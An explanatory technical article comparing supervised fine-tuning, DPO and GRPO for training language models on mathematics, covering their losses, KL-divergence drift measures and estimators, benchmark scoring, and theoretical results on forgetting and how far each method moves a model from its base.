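# Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO compared on mathematical reasoning: accuracy, over-fitting and drift from the base model

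## The three training methods and how drift is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are methods for training a language model further after it has learned to predict text. Developers use all three to improve mathematical reasoning, which suits such training because a program can usually check whether a final answer is right. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In DPO, it learns from pairs of solutions, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. SFT is the oldest method and has no single origin. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO. *DeepSeekMath*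 (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO as part of work on a language model for mathematics at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Besides the final score, a comparison of the methods has to check for over-fitting, where a model gains accuracy on its training problems but little on new ones, and for the loss of abilities the model had before training. Researchers often connect these failures with drift, the change in the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible responses. They usually measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

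### A language model as a policy

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and a program draws the next token from those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the response:

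π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and π is the model. The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions; here the action is the response. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings. Long responses have very small probabilities (200 tokens at 0.9 each come to about 7 in ten billion), so all three methods use logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum.

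The base model is the model before the training under study. It differs from one study to the next, so a drift figure means little unless the reader knows which starting point it refers to. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, shows a common sequence on the open 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. SFT started from the pretrained model, DPO from the model after SFT, and GRPO from the model after DPO. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) started every method from the same instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, which had already been trained to answer requests.

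### Supervised fine-tuning

The data for SFT are problems, each with a full worked solution. The solutions may come from people, from a stronger model, or from the model itself after a program has thrown out the wrong ones. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative log-probability of the given solution:

SFT loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ|x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

For each update, the training program feeds the problem and solution to the model and records the probability the model assigns to each solution token, given the correct tokens before it. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss is largest where the solution differs most from what the model would have written, whether in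 reasoning or wording.

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model generates no answers of its own to be checked. If it already solves a problem by a different method from the one in the data, the loss still pushes it towards the method in the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes SFT as a per-token update, in contrast to methods that rate a response as a whole.

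*WildTrace*'s SFT run went through its data twice at a learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) of 8 × 10⁻⁵, eighty times the 1 × 10⁻⁶ used in its DPO and GRPO runs. Part of any difference in drift between the SFT run and the other two may therefore come from the learning rate rather than the loss. Li used 1 × 10⁻⁶ throughout.

### Direct preference optimisation

Each DPO training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. In DPO's first applications, people judged which response was better, but for mathematics a program can do this. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the model generate a pool of answers to each problem, checked them, and picked one correct answer at random as preferred and one incorrect as rejected.

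The method also keeps a frozen copy of a model, the reference model π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model from which DPO starts. Where no such model is available, they first train one on the preferred responses. The loss for one pair is:

DPO loss = − log σ( β × [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction divides the probability of a response under the current model by its probability under the reference model. The term in brackets measures how much more training has favoured the preferred response than the rejected one.

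DPO derives its loss from an earlier RL objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, leaving a loss that requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

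At the first update the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one, the margin is 3. With β at 0.1, Li's setting, σ(0.1 × 3) is 0.57 and the loss has fallen to 0.55. The gradient raises log π(y⁺|x) and lowers log π(y⁻|x), both in proportion to σ(−0.3), which is 0.43. This weight shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

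The parameter β sets how far the model must move from the reference before the loss becomes small. For σ to reach 0.95, the margin must be about 29 when β is 0.1 but only about 3 when β is 1, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Published values vary widely; *WildTrace* used 5.

The DPO loss has no KL term to restrain the model on responses outside the data, since the reference model enters only through the preference pairs. The loss also depends only on the margin between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 3 as +2 and −1, but in the first pair the correct solution has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Some developers therefore add an SFT term to keep the absolute probability of the preferred response high. Lanchantin and colleagues also point out that no theorem establishes how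 much a fall in the DPO loss raises the expected reward.

### Group relative policy optimisation

GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older RL algorithm that trains a second network to predict how well a response will score. PPO uses this prediction as a baseline and makes responses that score above it more likely. The second network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it uses a lot of memory. Shao and colleagues removed it and used the average score of several responses to the same question as the baseline.

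One round of training runs as follows. The current model, frozen for the moment as π_old, generates G responses (rollouts) to each problem, and each response i receives a reward Rᵢ. In the original work the reward came from a learned reward model, whose own training data a rule had labelled by checking answers. Most later work on mathematics drops that model and uses a verifiable reward, 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. The program then computes the advantage of each response,

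Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and gives every token in the response that same advantage. Finally it adjusts the parameters to increase the following objective, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group:

min[ ρ × Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ] − β × (r − log r − 1)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under π_old. The last part is the optional drift penalty, where r is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model being updated.

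If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65 and that of each wrong answer −0.38, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage on a hard problem than on an easy one.

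If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, and only the drift penalty, if there is one, still applies. Similarly, DPO can't form a pair from answers that are all right or all wrong. In one set of runs by Lanchantin and colleagues on NuminaMath, a large collection of problems, roughly half the problems in each batch dropped out for this reason.

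This happens less often with larger groups. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, a group of 8 contains no correct answer in 85% of cases, and a group of 64 contains none in 27%. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, *WildTrace* used 8, and Li used 4.

Clipping limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the probability of a token. If a token had probability 0.10 when the model generated it and ε is 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12 when the advantage is positive and decreases below 0.08 when it is negative. Some recipes use a larger ε for the upper limit, such as 0.272 in *WildTrace*. Clipping always compares the model with the policy that generated the current batch, so it does not bound drift from the base model, and small changes can add up over many batches. When each batch is used for a single update, as in Shao and colleagues'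 runs, ρ is exactly 1 at that update and clipping has no effect.

The drift penalty is a separate term, and its coefficient β was 0.04 in the original work. Li set β to zero, and many recent recipes for reasoning models do the same; experiments are needed to tell whether the penalty helps. Lanchantin and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation or average over the length of a response. Without the division, the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. Two papers that report results for "GRPO" may therefore have trained with noticeably different objectives.

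### Where the responses come from

Shao and colleagues wrote the updates of all these methods in a common form. Each update takes a response from some source and moves its log-probability up or down in proportion to a coefficient. For SFT, the coefficient is 1 for every token. For DPO, it is positive for the preferred response and negative for the rejected one, and its size depends on the margin. For GRPO without a drift penalty, it is the advantage, unless clipping applies. The methods therefore differ in where the responses come from and whether the coefficient for a wrong answer is negative.

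| Method | Source of the responses | Pushes wrong answers down? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on given solutions | People or another model | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The starting model, sampled once; only correct answers kept | No |
| Online rejection sampling | The model as it now is; only correct answers kept | No |
| DPO, offline | The starting model or another model | Yes |
| DPO, online | The model as it now is | Yes |
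| GRPO | The model as it now is | Yes |

SFT lowers the probability of wrong answers indirectly. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of one response must lower that of others, but SFT does not specifically target the wrong ones.

Responses are on-policy if the model generates them in its current state, and off-policy if they come from a person, another model or an earlier version. They are offline if they exist before training begins, and online if they are generated as it proceeds. If a model generates its own DPO pairs before training, the pairs are offline, but they are on-policy at the first update and become steadily less so as the model changes. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the number of updates, s, between refreshes of the generating model. Offline DPO never refreshes it, online DPO refreshes it after every update (s = 1), and they called settings such as s =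 10 or s = 100 semi-online. DPO's loss therefore doesn't require offline data, although people usually train it that way. GRPO allows a narrower range of settings because clipping corrects for only a small difference between the current model and the one that generated the rollouts.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested all four combinations of on-policy or offline training, with or without negative examples, to find which factor explains the smaller drift they had seen in RL. GRPO was the on-policy method with negative examples, and SFT was the offline method without them. The on-policy method without negative examples was a form of online rejection sampling, which gives correct rollouts a reward of 1 and wrong ones no weight. The offline method with negative examples was SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. Few studies separate the two factors so cleanly.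 Li's SFT models learned from the gold solutions that come with the problems, while the DPO models learned from pairs that the model had generated, so a gap between them could be due to the loss or to the data.

### KL divergence in two directions

The KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) × log( p(y)/q(y) ),

where the sum runs over every possible response y. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The RLHF Book's *Q&A 2*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, explains it as a coding cost: the extra length needed, on average, to record data from p with a code designed for q. People in the field speak of "KL distance", but swapping p and q changes the result, so it is no true distance.

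Suppose a problem has two correct routes to its answer, algebra and trial and error. The base model takes each of them half the time, and after training the model takes algebra 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat:

- Forward KL, KL(base || trained) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats.
- Reverse KL, KL(trained || base) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats.

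Accuracy has not changed, since both routes are correct, but the model has drifted. If training continues until algebra reaches 99%, forward KL rises to 1.61 and reverse KL to only 0.64. As the share of trial and error approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Forward KL is therefore more sensitive to behaviour that training has made rare or removed, while reverse KL is more sensitive to new behaviour that was rare in the base model. For example, a model that starts at 99% algebra and ends at an even split has a reverse KL of 1.61 and a forward KL of 0.64.

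The drift penalty in RL is a reverse KL, because training samples from the current policy. Shenfeld and colleagues measured drift in both directions, on the prompts of the newly trained task. The forward KL used to measure drift is different from the one that SFT minimises. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising KL(data || trained), the forward KL from the training data to the model. This divergence shrinks as SFT succeeds, while the forward KL from the base model usually grows during the same run.

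### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can compute the sum exactly for two large language models because the set of possible responses is infinite. Amini and colleagues describe the usual estimate, which draws responses from p, scores the same tokens under both models, and averages log(p/q). Estimating reverse KL therefore requires responses from the trained model, while estimating forward KL requires responses from the base model.

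The average is right in the long run, but single samples scatter widely and many are negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that RL programmers still rely on, compared this estimator with two others. Let r be q(y)/p(y), so that for a drift penalty r is the reference probability over the current probability:

- k₁ = −log r, the plain log-ratio;
- k₂ = ½ (log r)²;
- k₃ = r − log r − 1, the form in GRPO's penalty.

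In the two-route example, with the base model as the reference, r is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 when the trained model uses algebra and 0.5/0.1 = 5 when it uses trial and error. The corresponding values are 0.59 and −1.61 for k₁, and 0.14 and 2.39 for k₃. Weighted 90 to 10, k₁ and k₃ both average to the true value of 0.37, while k₂ averages 0.28, which is too low. Adding r − 1 to k₁ gives k₃. This does not change the mean, because r − 1 averages to zero over samples from p, and the result is never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

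Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k₁ was 20 times the true value and that of k₃ was 1.42 times. When the true divergence was 0.5, k₃'s advantage nearly disappeared, with ratios of 2 for k₁ and 1.7 for k₃. Amini and colleagues add that k₃ is not guaranteed to have a smaller standard deviation than k₁. Its standard deviation can even be unbounded, because r becomes very large when the model samples a token that it considers very unlikely but the reference does not. They instead sum over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response, which gives the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position.

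An accurate estimator of KL can still give the wrong gradient in training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that putting k₃ directly into the loss, as GRPO does, produces a biased gradient for reverse KL. The expected gradient at each token is the expected value of −r times the gradient of log π. Weighting by r turns an average over the current policy's tokens into an average over the reference model's, so at each position the gradient is that of the opposite divergence, KL(reference || current). Of the four arrangements the paper tested, only subtracting k₁ from the reward gave the correct gradient.

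All of this assumes that the samples come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists k₁, k₂ and k₃ as biased when the rollouts come from an older policy. The documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a library function for k₃, states that the result estimates neither direction of KL if the tokens come from any source other than the current policy. A "KL" computed on a fixed set of reference solutions may still indicate change, but it is a different quantity.

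KL figures from different papers are hard to compare, even when each is sound, because KL can be summed or averaged over the tokens in a response. The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of its per-token terms. At 0.002 nats per token, a 300-token answer has a KL of 0.6 and a 5,000-token answer has a KL of 10. The sample code in Lambert's lecture sums the per-token terms, while GRPO's objective averages them, so the same model can be reported with a KL of 10 or 0.002. Training that lengthens responses raises the summed figure even if the change per token stays constant.

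The choice of prompts matters as much, because the reported number is an average over them. A model trained on algebra problems may have changed a lot on algebra but hardly at all on requests for recipes. The choice of reference can also mislead. In the iterative version of GRPO that Shao and colleagues describe, each new round uses the current policy as its reference, so the logged KL restarts from zero even though the policy has already drifted from the base model.

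An average also hides how the change is spread across tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared two RL-trained models with their base model token by token. More than 83% of positions showed almost no divergence in one model, and more than 98% in the other, so a small mean came from a few large shifts. The paper used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but is symmetric and cannot exceed log 2. It also stays defined when one model gives a token zero probability, as happens when sampling cuts off unlikely tokens.

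### Benchmarks and measures of accuracy

Most of the evidence rests on four sets of problems:

- GSM8K holds grade-school word problems, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing.
- MATH holds problems from school mathematics competitions, with 5,000 in its test set.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test set, cheaper to run.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a much harder contest with 30 problems a year and whole numbers as answers.

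Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Two models can have the same pass@1 but different pass@k. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@8 of 99.6% and the second has a pass@8 of 50%. A third measure, maj@k, scores the most frequent of k answers.

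Scores on small test sets are noisy. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so *Sparse but Critical* drew 32 responses to each problem. Even with 50 responses per problem, Lanchantin and colleagues reported standard errors of 4 to 7 points on AMC23, another small competition set, compared with less than 2 on MATH-500. Li instead scored one response per problem, taking the most probable token at every step. This removes the randomness from sampling but not from training, which can be large. Two DPO runs on the 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed scored 16.45% and 12.43% on GSM8K.

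To mark a response, a program must first extract the answer. Strict extraction accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, while flexible extraction may accept, for example, the last number in the response. Checkers also differ in whether they treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. The extraction method matters in training as well as testing. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the reward depends only on the text inside a marked box, so a right answer outside the box scores 0 and the model learns, in part, where to write its answer.

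In Li's results for the same 3-billion-parameter model, whether SFT appears to help depends on how answers are extracted. Before training, the model scored 10.69% on GSM8K under strict extraction and 62.9% under flexible extraction. SFT raised the strict score by nearly 8 points, to 18.35%. But the gap between the two scores after SFT was 26.2 points, which puts the flexible score at about 45%, down about 18 points.

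## What theory says about how far each method moves

SFT and KL-penalised RL both reduce the KL divergence between the model and a target distribution, but they measure it in opposite directions and have different targets. DPO has the same target as penalised RL but learns about it only from pairs of responses.

To illustrate the differences, suppose the base model answers a problem wrongly with probability 0.50 and writes correct solutions A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

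### SFT and the distribution of its data

Let p be the distribution that the worked solutions come from, for example a stronger model's answers to prompt x. Averaged over these solutions, the SFT loss is −Σ p(y|x) log π(y|x). Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits it into two parts:

average SFT loss = KL(p || π) + H(p)

The entropy H(p) measures how varied the solutions are and does not depend on the model. Lowering the loss therefore lowers KL(p || π), and the minimum is at π = p. The base model sets where training starts, but it does not appear in the formula and so does not affect the minimum.

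The formula also gives the drift of a model that fits its data exactly. Such a model's reverse KL is KL(p || base), which equals the SFT loss before training minus H(p). If a teacher always writes solution C, H(p) is zero and the loss before training is −ln 0.05. A student that copies this teacher perfectly therefore ends up 3.0 nats from the base model, though most runs stop well before a perfect fit.

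### Penalised reinforcement learning and its optimum

As in the derivation of DPO, the best possible policy for RL with a drift penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Solving this for the reward and substituting the result into the objective, the expected reward minus β × KL(π || π_ref), gives

objective = −β × KL(π || π*) + β log Z(x).

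Since Z does not depend on π, maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π || π*). *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) both give this derivation. The model is the first argument of this divergence, whereas SFT puts the data first. If the base model is the reference, it is also part of the target π*.

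With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/β) and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1, so solutions A, B and C keep their ratio of 6 to 3 to 1. If the reference model is right with probability q, the optimum is right with probability q·exp(1/β) / (q·exp(1/β) + 1 − q). For the invented problem, this is 73% when β is 1 and 99.995% when β is 0.1. For a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, it is 0.3% and 96%, so the penalty limits accuracy most on hard problems.

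*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a penalty always leaves a gap below perfect accuracy. The proof splits the divergence by correctness. If the policy is right with probability z and the reference with probability q, then

KL(π || π_ref) = KL(z || q) + z × KL(correct part) + (1 − z) × KL(wrong part).

Here KL(z || q) depends only on the two accuracies, and the other terms measure how differently the two models spread probability among correct responses and among wrong ones. Changing the proportions within either group adds to the divergence without improving accuracy, so the optimum keeps them unchanged. KL(π_ref || π) splits in the same way, with q instead of z as the weight. At any given accuracy, keeping the original proportions therefore minimises the KL divergence in both directions.

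The direction of the KL divergence still affects how strict a penalty is. With β at 0.1, a penalty on KL(π_ref || π) would hold accuracy on the invented problem to 95%, compared with 99.995% for a penalty on KL(π || π_ref). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the objective with KL(π_ref || π) consists of the usual RL term plus a term that trains the model to imitate the reference model, including its mistakes.

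When β is zero, every policy that is always right has the same reward, including one that always writes C. The objective no longer determines how far the model moves, so any tendency to stay close to the base model must come from the training process.

### DPO and the responses outside its pairs

DPO starts from the same optimum, where differences in log(π*/π_ref) between responses are proportional to differences in reward. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this relationship in reverse, using the log-ratio between a small model's versions before and after RL as a reward to train other models. This training raised Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3% on AIME 2024, which suggests that the log-ratio carries usable information about the reward.

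The DPO loss is a cross-entropy, like the SFT loss, but over which of two responses is better. Minimising this loss recovers π* if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy is flexible enough, and the pairs cover all possible responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum when the sampling distribution and the reference model both give every response a positive probability. That optimum has no formula in general, and depends on how often each response appears in the pairs.

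Training on mathematics problems with a checker breaks these conditions in two ways. First, the checker always ranks the correct response above the incorrect one, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite difference in reward, so no finite margin minimises the loss. Second, the preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of the possible solutions.

To see what poor coverage allows, split the wrong half of the invented problem into a common mistake W, with probability 0.40, and a rarer one V, with 0.10. Suppose the only training pair prefers A to W. Both trained policies below have the same margin, and so the same DPO loss for any β:

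| Policy | A | B | C | W | V | Accuracy | Margin | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct solutions scaled up | 0.594 | 0.297 | 0.099 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 99% | 4.6 | 0.64 |
| Most probability moved to V | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.924 | 7.5% | 4.6 | 1.94 |

An RL penalty would reflect the change in the last row, because the policy would now generate V in most of its rollouts, but the DPO loss can't, because V appears in no pair. Which of the two policies a real run approaches depends on how the network generalises from its pairs, and the loss doesn't guarantee either outcome.

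### The nearest policy that is always right

For training without a penalty, the main theoretical result is a lemma from Shenfeld and colleagues, which covers a finite set of responses with a 0/1 reward. It states that discarding the wrong responses and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point.

The proof is short. Let P be the base model's total probability of being right, and let base⁺ be the base model restricted to correct responses and rescaled. For any policy q that is always right,

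KL(q || base) = KL(q || base⁺) − ln P.

The last term is the same for every such policy, and the first is zero only when q equals base⁺. In the invented problem P is 0.5, so perfect accuracy costs at least ln 2:

| Policy | A | B | C | Accuracy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions kept in proportion | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100% | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.20 |
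| Always C, copied from a teacher | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | ln 20 = 3.0 |

Copying the teacher moves the model more than four times as far for the same accuracy. The extra distance comes from the teacher's choice of solution. SFT on the model's own correct answers, in their original proportions, trains the model toward the 0.69-nat policy. The minimum distance also rises with difficulty. For a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts, it is 6.9 nats with any method.

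The accompanying theorem concerns policy gradient, the family of RL algorithms that includes GRPO. With a 0/1 reward, the gradient of the expected reward points in the same direction as the gradient of an SFT step on the model's own correct responses. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore describe training as a cycle of sampling responses from the current policy, keeping the correct ones, and fitting the model to them. Under their assumptions, the cycle converges to the policy with the smallest KL(trained || base) among those in the model family that always answer correctly.

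Some of the assumptions are harmless. The set of responses is finite for any model with a maximum response length. Others fail for real networks:

- The policies must form an exponential family, in which averaging the log-probabilities of two members and rescaling gives another member. (The main text of the paper calls the family convex.) Neural networks do not in general have this property, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that this may prevent exact convergence.
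- Some policy in the family must be always right. A softmax network gives every response a positive probability, so it can approach such a policy but never equal it. Real models also have problems that they never learn to solve.
- Each fit must be exact, or the errors of all the fits must add up to a finite total. In practice, RL takes a small gradient step and then samples again.

Even in the invented problem, it matters how well the policy fits the correct samples. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each of A, B, C and the wrong answer, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training follows the exact gradient of accuracy. A complete fit to the correct samples would reproduce their proportions, but a gradient step raises each correct solution's score in proportion to how often the policy samples it. A's score therefore rises six times as fast as C's at first, and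 A pulls further ahead. At 99% accuracy, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.88, 0.09 and 0.02, and the reverse KL is 0.84 nats, compared with 0.64 for the proportional policy at the same accuracy. With further training, the policy approaches always producing A, which has a reverse KL of 1.20 nats. On a single problem, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the length of these steps but not their direction.

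Gradient training here moves the policy far less than imitating C would, but it does not find the nearest correct policy. The practical claim that on-policy training favours solutions close to the base model is therefore better supported than the theorem's claim that it finds the closest one.

The theorem also concerns KL(trained || base), whereas KL(base || trained) best predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. A policy that is never wrong has an infinite KL(base || trained), because it gives zero probability to mistakes that the base model makes. At any fixed accuracy below 100%, keeping the proportions minimises both divergences. But a policy that concentrates on A leaves little probability for B and C, which increases KL(base || trained) more than KL(trained || base).

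Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that this kind of concentration is the normal outcome. They define a strategy as a group of responses that rise and fall together under training updates, and they found that these groups roughly match different solution methods. They prove that under GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, the model will very likely put nearly all its probability for a problem on one strategy after an initial period. The theorem's conditions include a small learning rate, long responses, and accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 1.

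Huang and colleagues also prove that a fixed KL penalty need not prevent the concentration. The penalty preserved the ratio of A to B to C in the optimum above because the policy could raise the probability of exactly the correct responses, whereas they give each strategy a single effective reward. Suppose that algebra gives the right answer 90% of the time and trial and error 60%. In the first case, the optimum multiplies the ratio of algebra to trial and error by about 1.5. In the second, with a reward difference of 0.3 and β at 0.04, it multiplies the ratio by exp(7.5), or about 1,800. A real network presumably falls somewhere between the two, since it can learn to avoid some errors within a method but can't recognise every wrong response in advance.

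### Old and new behaviour as two modes

None of these results explains why a model should lose an ability unrelated to the training problems. A common intuition even predicts that RL should abandon more old behaviour than SFT. On this view, SFT minimises KL(target || model), which is "mode-covering" because the penalty is severe wherever the target has probability and the model has none, so the model spreads out. RL minimises KL(model || target), which is "mode-seeking" because the model can settle on one peak of the target and ignore the others.

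Chen and colleagues tested this intuition in a simulation with bell curves on a line. The ideal policy had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The SFT-like method trained on samples from the new peak, while the RL-like method used samples from the policy being trained. The researchers measured the share of each peak's area that the trained policy overlapped, and compared the methods once overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

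| Trained policy | Loss of old overlap, KL(target \|\| model) | Loss of old overlap, KL(model \|\| target) |
|---|---|---|
| One peak | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two peaks | 0.12 | Almost none |

When the policy has a single peak, that peak has to move from the old task to the new one, and the SFT-like objective loses slightly less of the old task because it widens the peak along the way. With two peaks, one on the old task and one spare, the RL-like objective moves the spare peak towards the new task and leaves the old one in place. The SFT-like objective first widens the spare peak and then takes probability from the old peak to cover the new task. Chen and colleagues consider the two-peak case closer to a language model, which already has many kinds of behaviour. That is plausible, but the simulation's result depends on the assumption that a separate component is available for the new task.

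*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves theorems about the two-peak picture. In the simplest case, the model already matches both peaks exactly and learns only the weight w on the old one. When SFT uses only new data and the peaks do not overlap, its loss is ln(1/(1 − w)). The loss is 0.69 at w = 0.5, 0.11 at w = 0.1, and zero only at w = 0, where the old behaviour is completely gone. When the peaks overlap, the formula is more complicated, but the minimum is still at w = 0.

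In the analysis, RL minimises KL(model || target), where the target gives the old behaviour a fixed weight. If that weight is one half, the minimum is at w = 0.5. The new peak also exerts little pull on an old peak that is already in the right place. The bound on that pull contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. This factor falls from 0.61 at δ = 2 to 0.011 at δ = 6.

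The comparison varies the target as well as the direction of the KL divergence, because the RL target includes the old behaviour and the SFT target does not. If the target were the new data alone, KL(model || target) would also be smallest at w = 0. Conversely, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that SFT retains the old behaviour if its data include some of it. With 20% old samples, the best value of w is 0.2.

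RL with a drift penalty has a target that contains the reference model's behaviour, but the reward changes how much probability that behaviour gets. If the old behaviour earns less reward on the new task and the penalty is weak, it keeps only a small share of the probability. The same paper reaches this conclusion for TTT-Discover, a method whose objective favours high-reward responses. Without a strong enough KL term, TTT-Discover can move all the probability to the peak with the higher reward. RL without any penalty has no such target, so the theorem does not explain why it retains old abilities.

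The exact formulas leave out sampling error. If the old behaviour has a weight of 1%, a batch of 64 responses contains no example of it 53% of the time, and the update is then computed as if only the new behaviour existed. Mixing in 5% old samples, and reweighting the samples to correct for the change, lowers that chance to 2%. GRPO can miss rare solutions in a similar way, since a group of eight rollouts from the invented base model contains no instance of C 66% of the time.

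The two-peak model also has no prompts, so old and new behaviour compete for the same total probability, as A and C do in the invented problem. In a language model, probabilities add up to 1 separately for each prompt, so making a better algebra answer more likely does not directly make a history answer less likely. Any loss there must come through the parameters that both answers share, so testing for forgetting requires experiments on other tasks.

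### How far GRPO is a form of DPO

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, whose subtitle is "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", argue that the two methods rest on the same mechanism. Suppose that a fraction s of a group's responses is correct. With 0/1 rewards, each correct response has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and each wrong one has −√(s/(1 − s)). Adding these up, and ignoring clipping and the division by response length, gives

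GRPO update = √(s(1 − s)) × [ average of ∇log π over correct responses − average of ∇log π over wrong responses ].

The corresponding update for one DPO pair is

DPO update = β × σ(−β × margin) × [ ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻) ].

DPO and GRPO both raise the probability of correct responses and lower that of wrong ones. Both take the difference between the log-probability gradients of correct and wrong responses and multiply it by a positive number. In a group of eight responses with two correct, GRPO averages this difference over all twelve possible pairs of a correct and a wrong response, and its multiplier is 0.433.

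Other papers contain versions of the same result. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states it as an equivalence "up to positive weighting", for updates that treat each response as a whole and don't use clipping. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a pairwise form of the GRPO objective that keeps the clipping.

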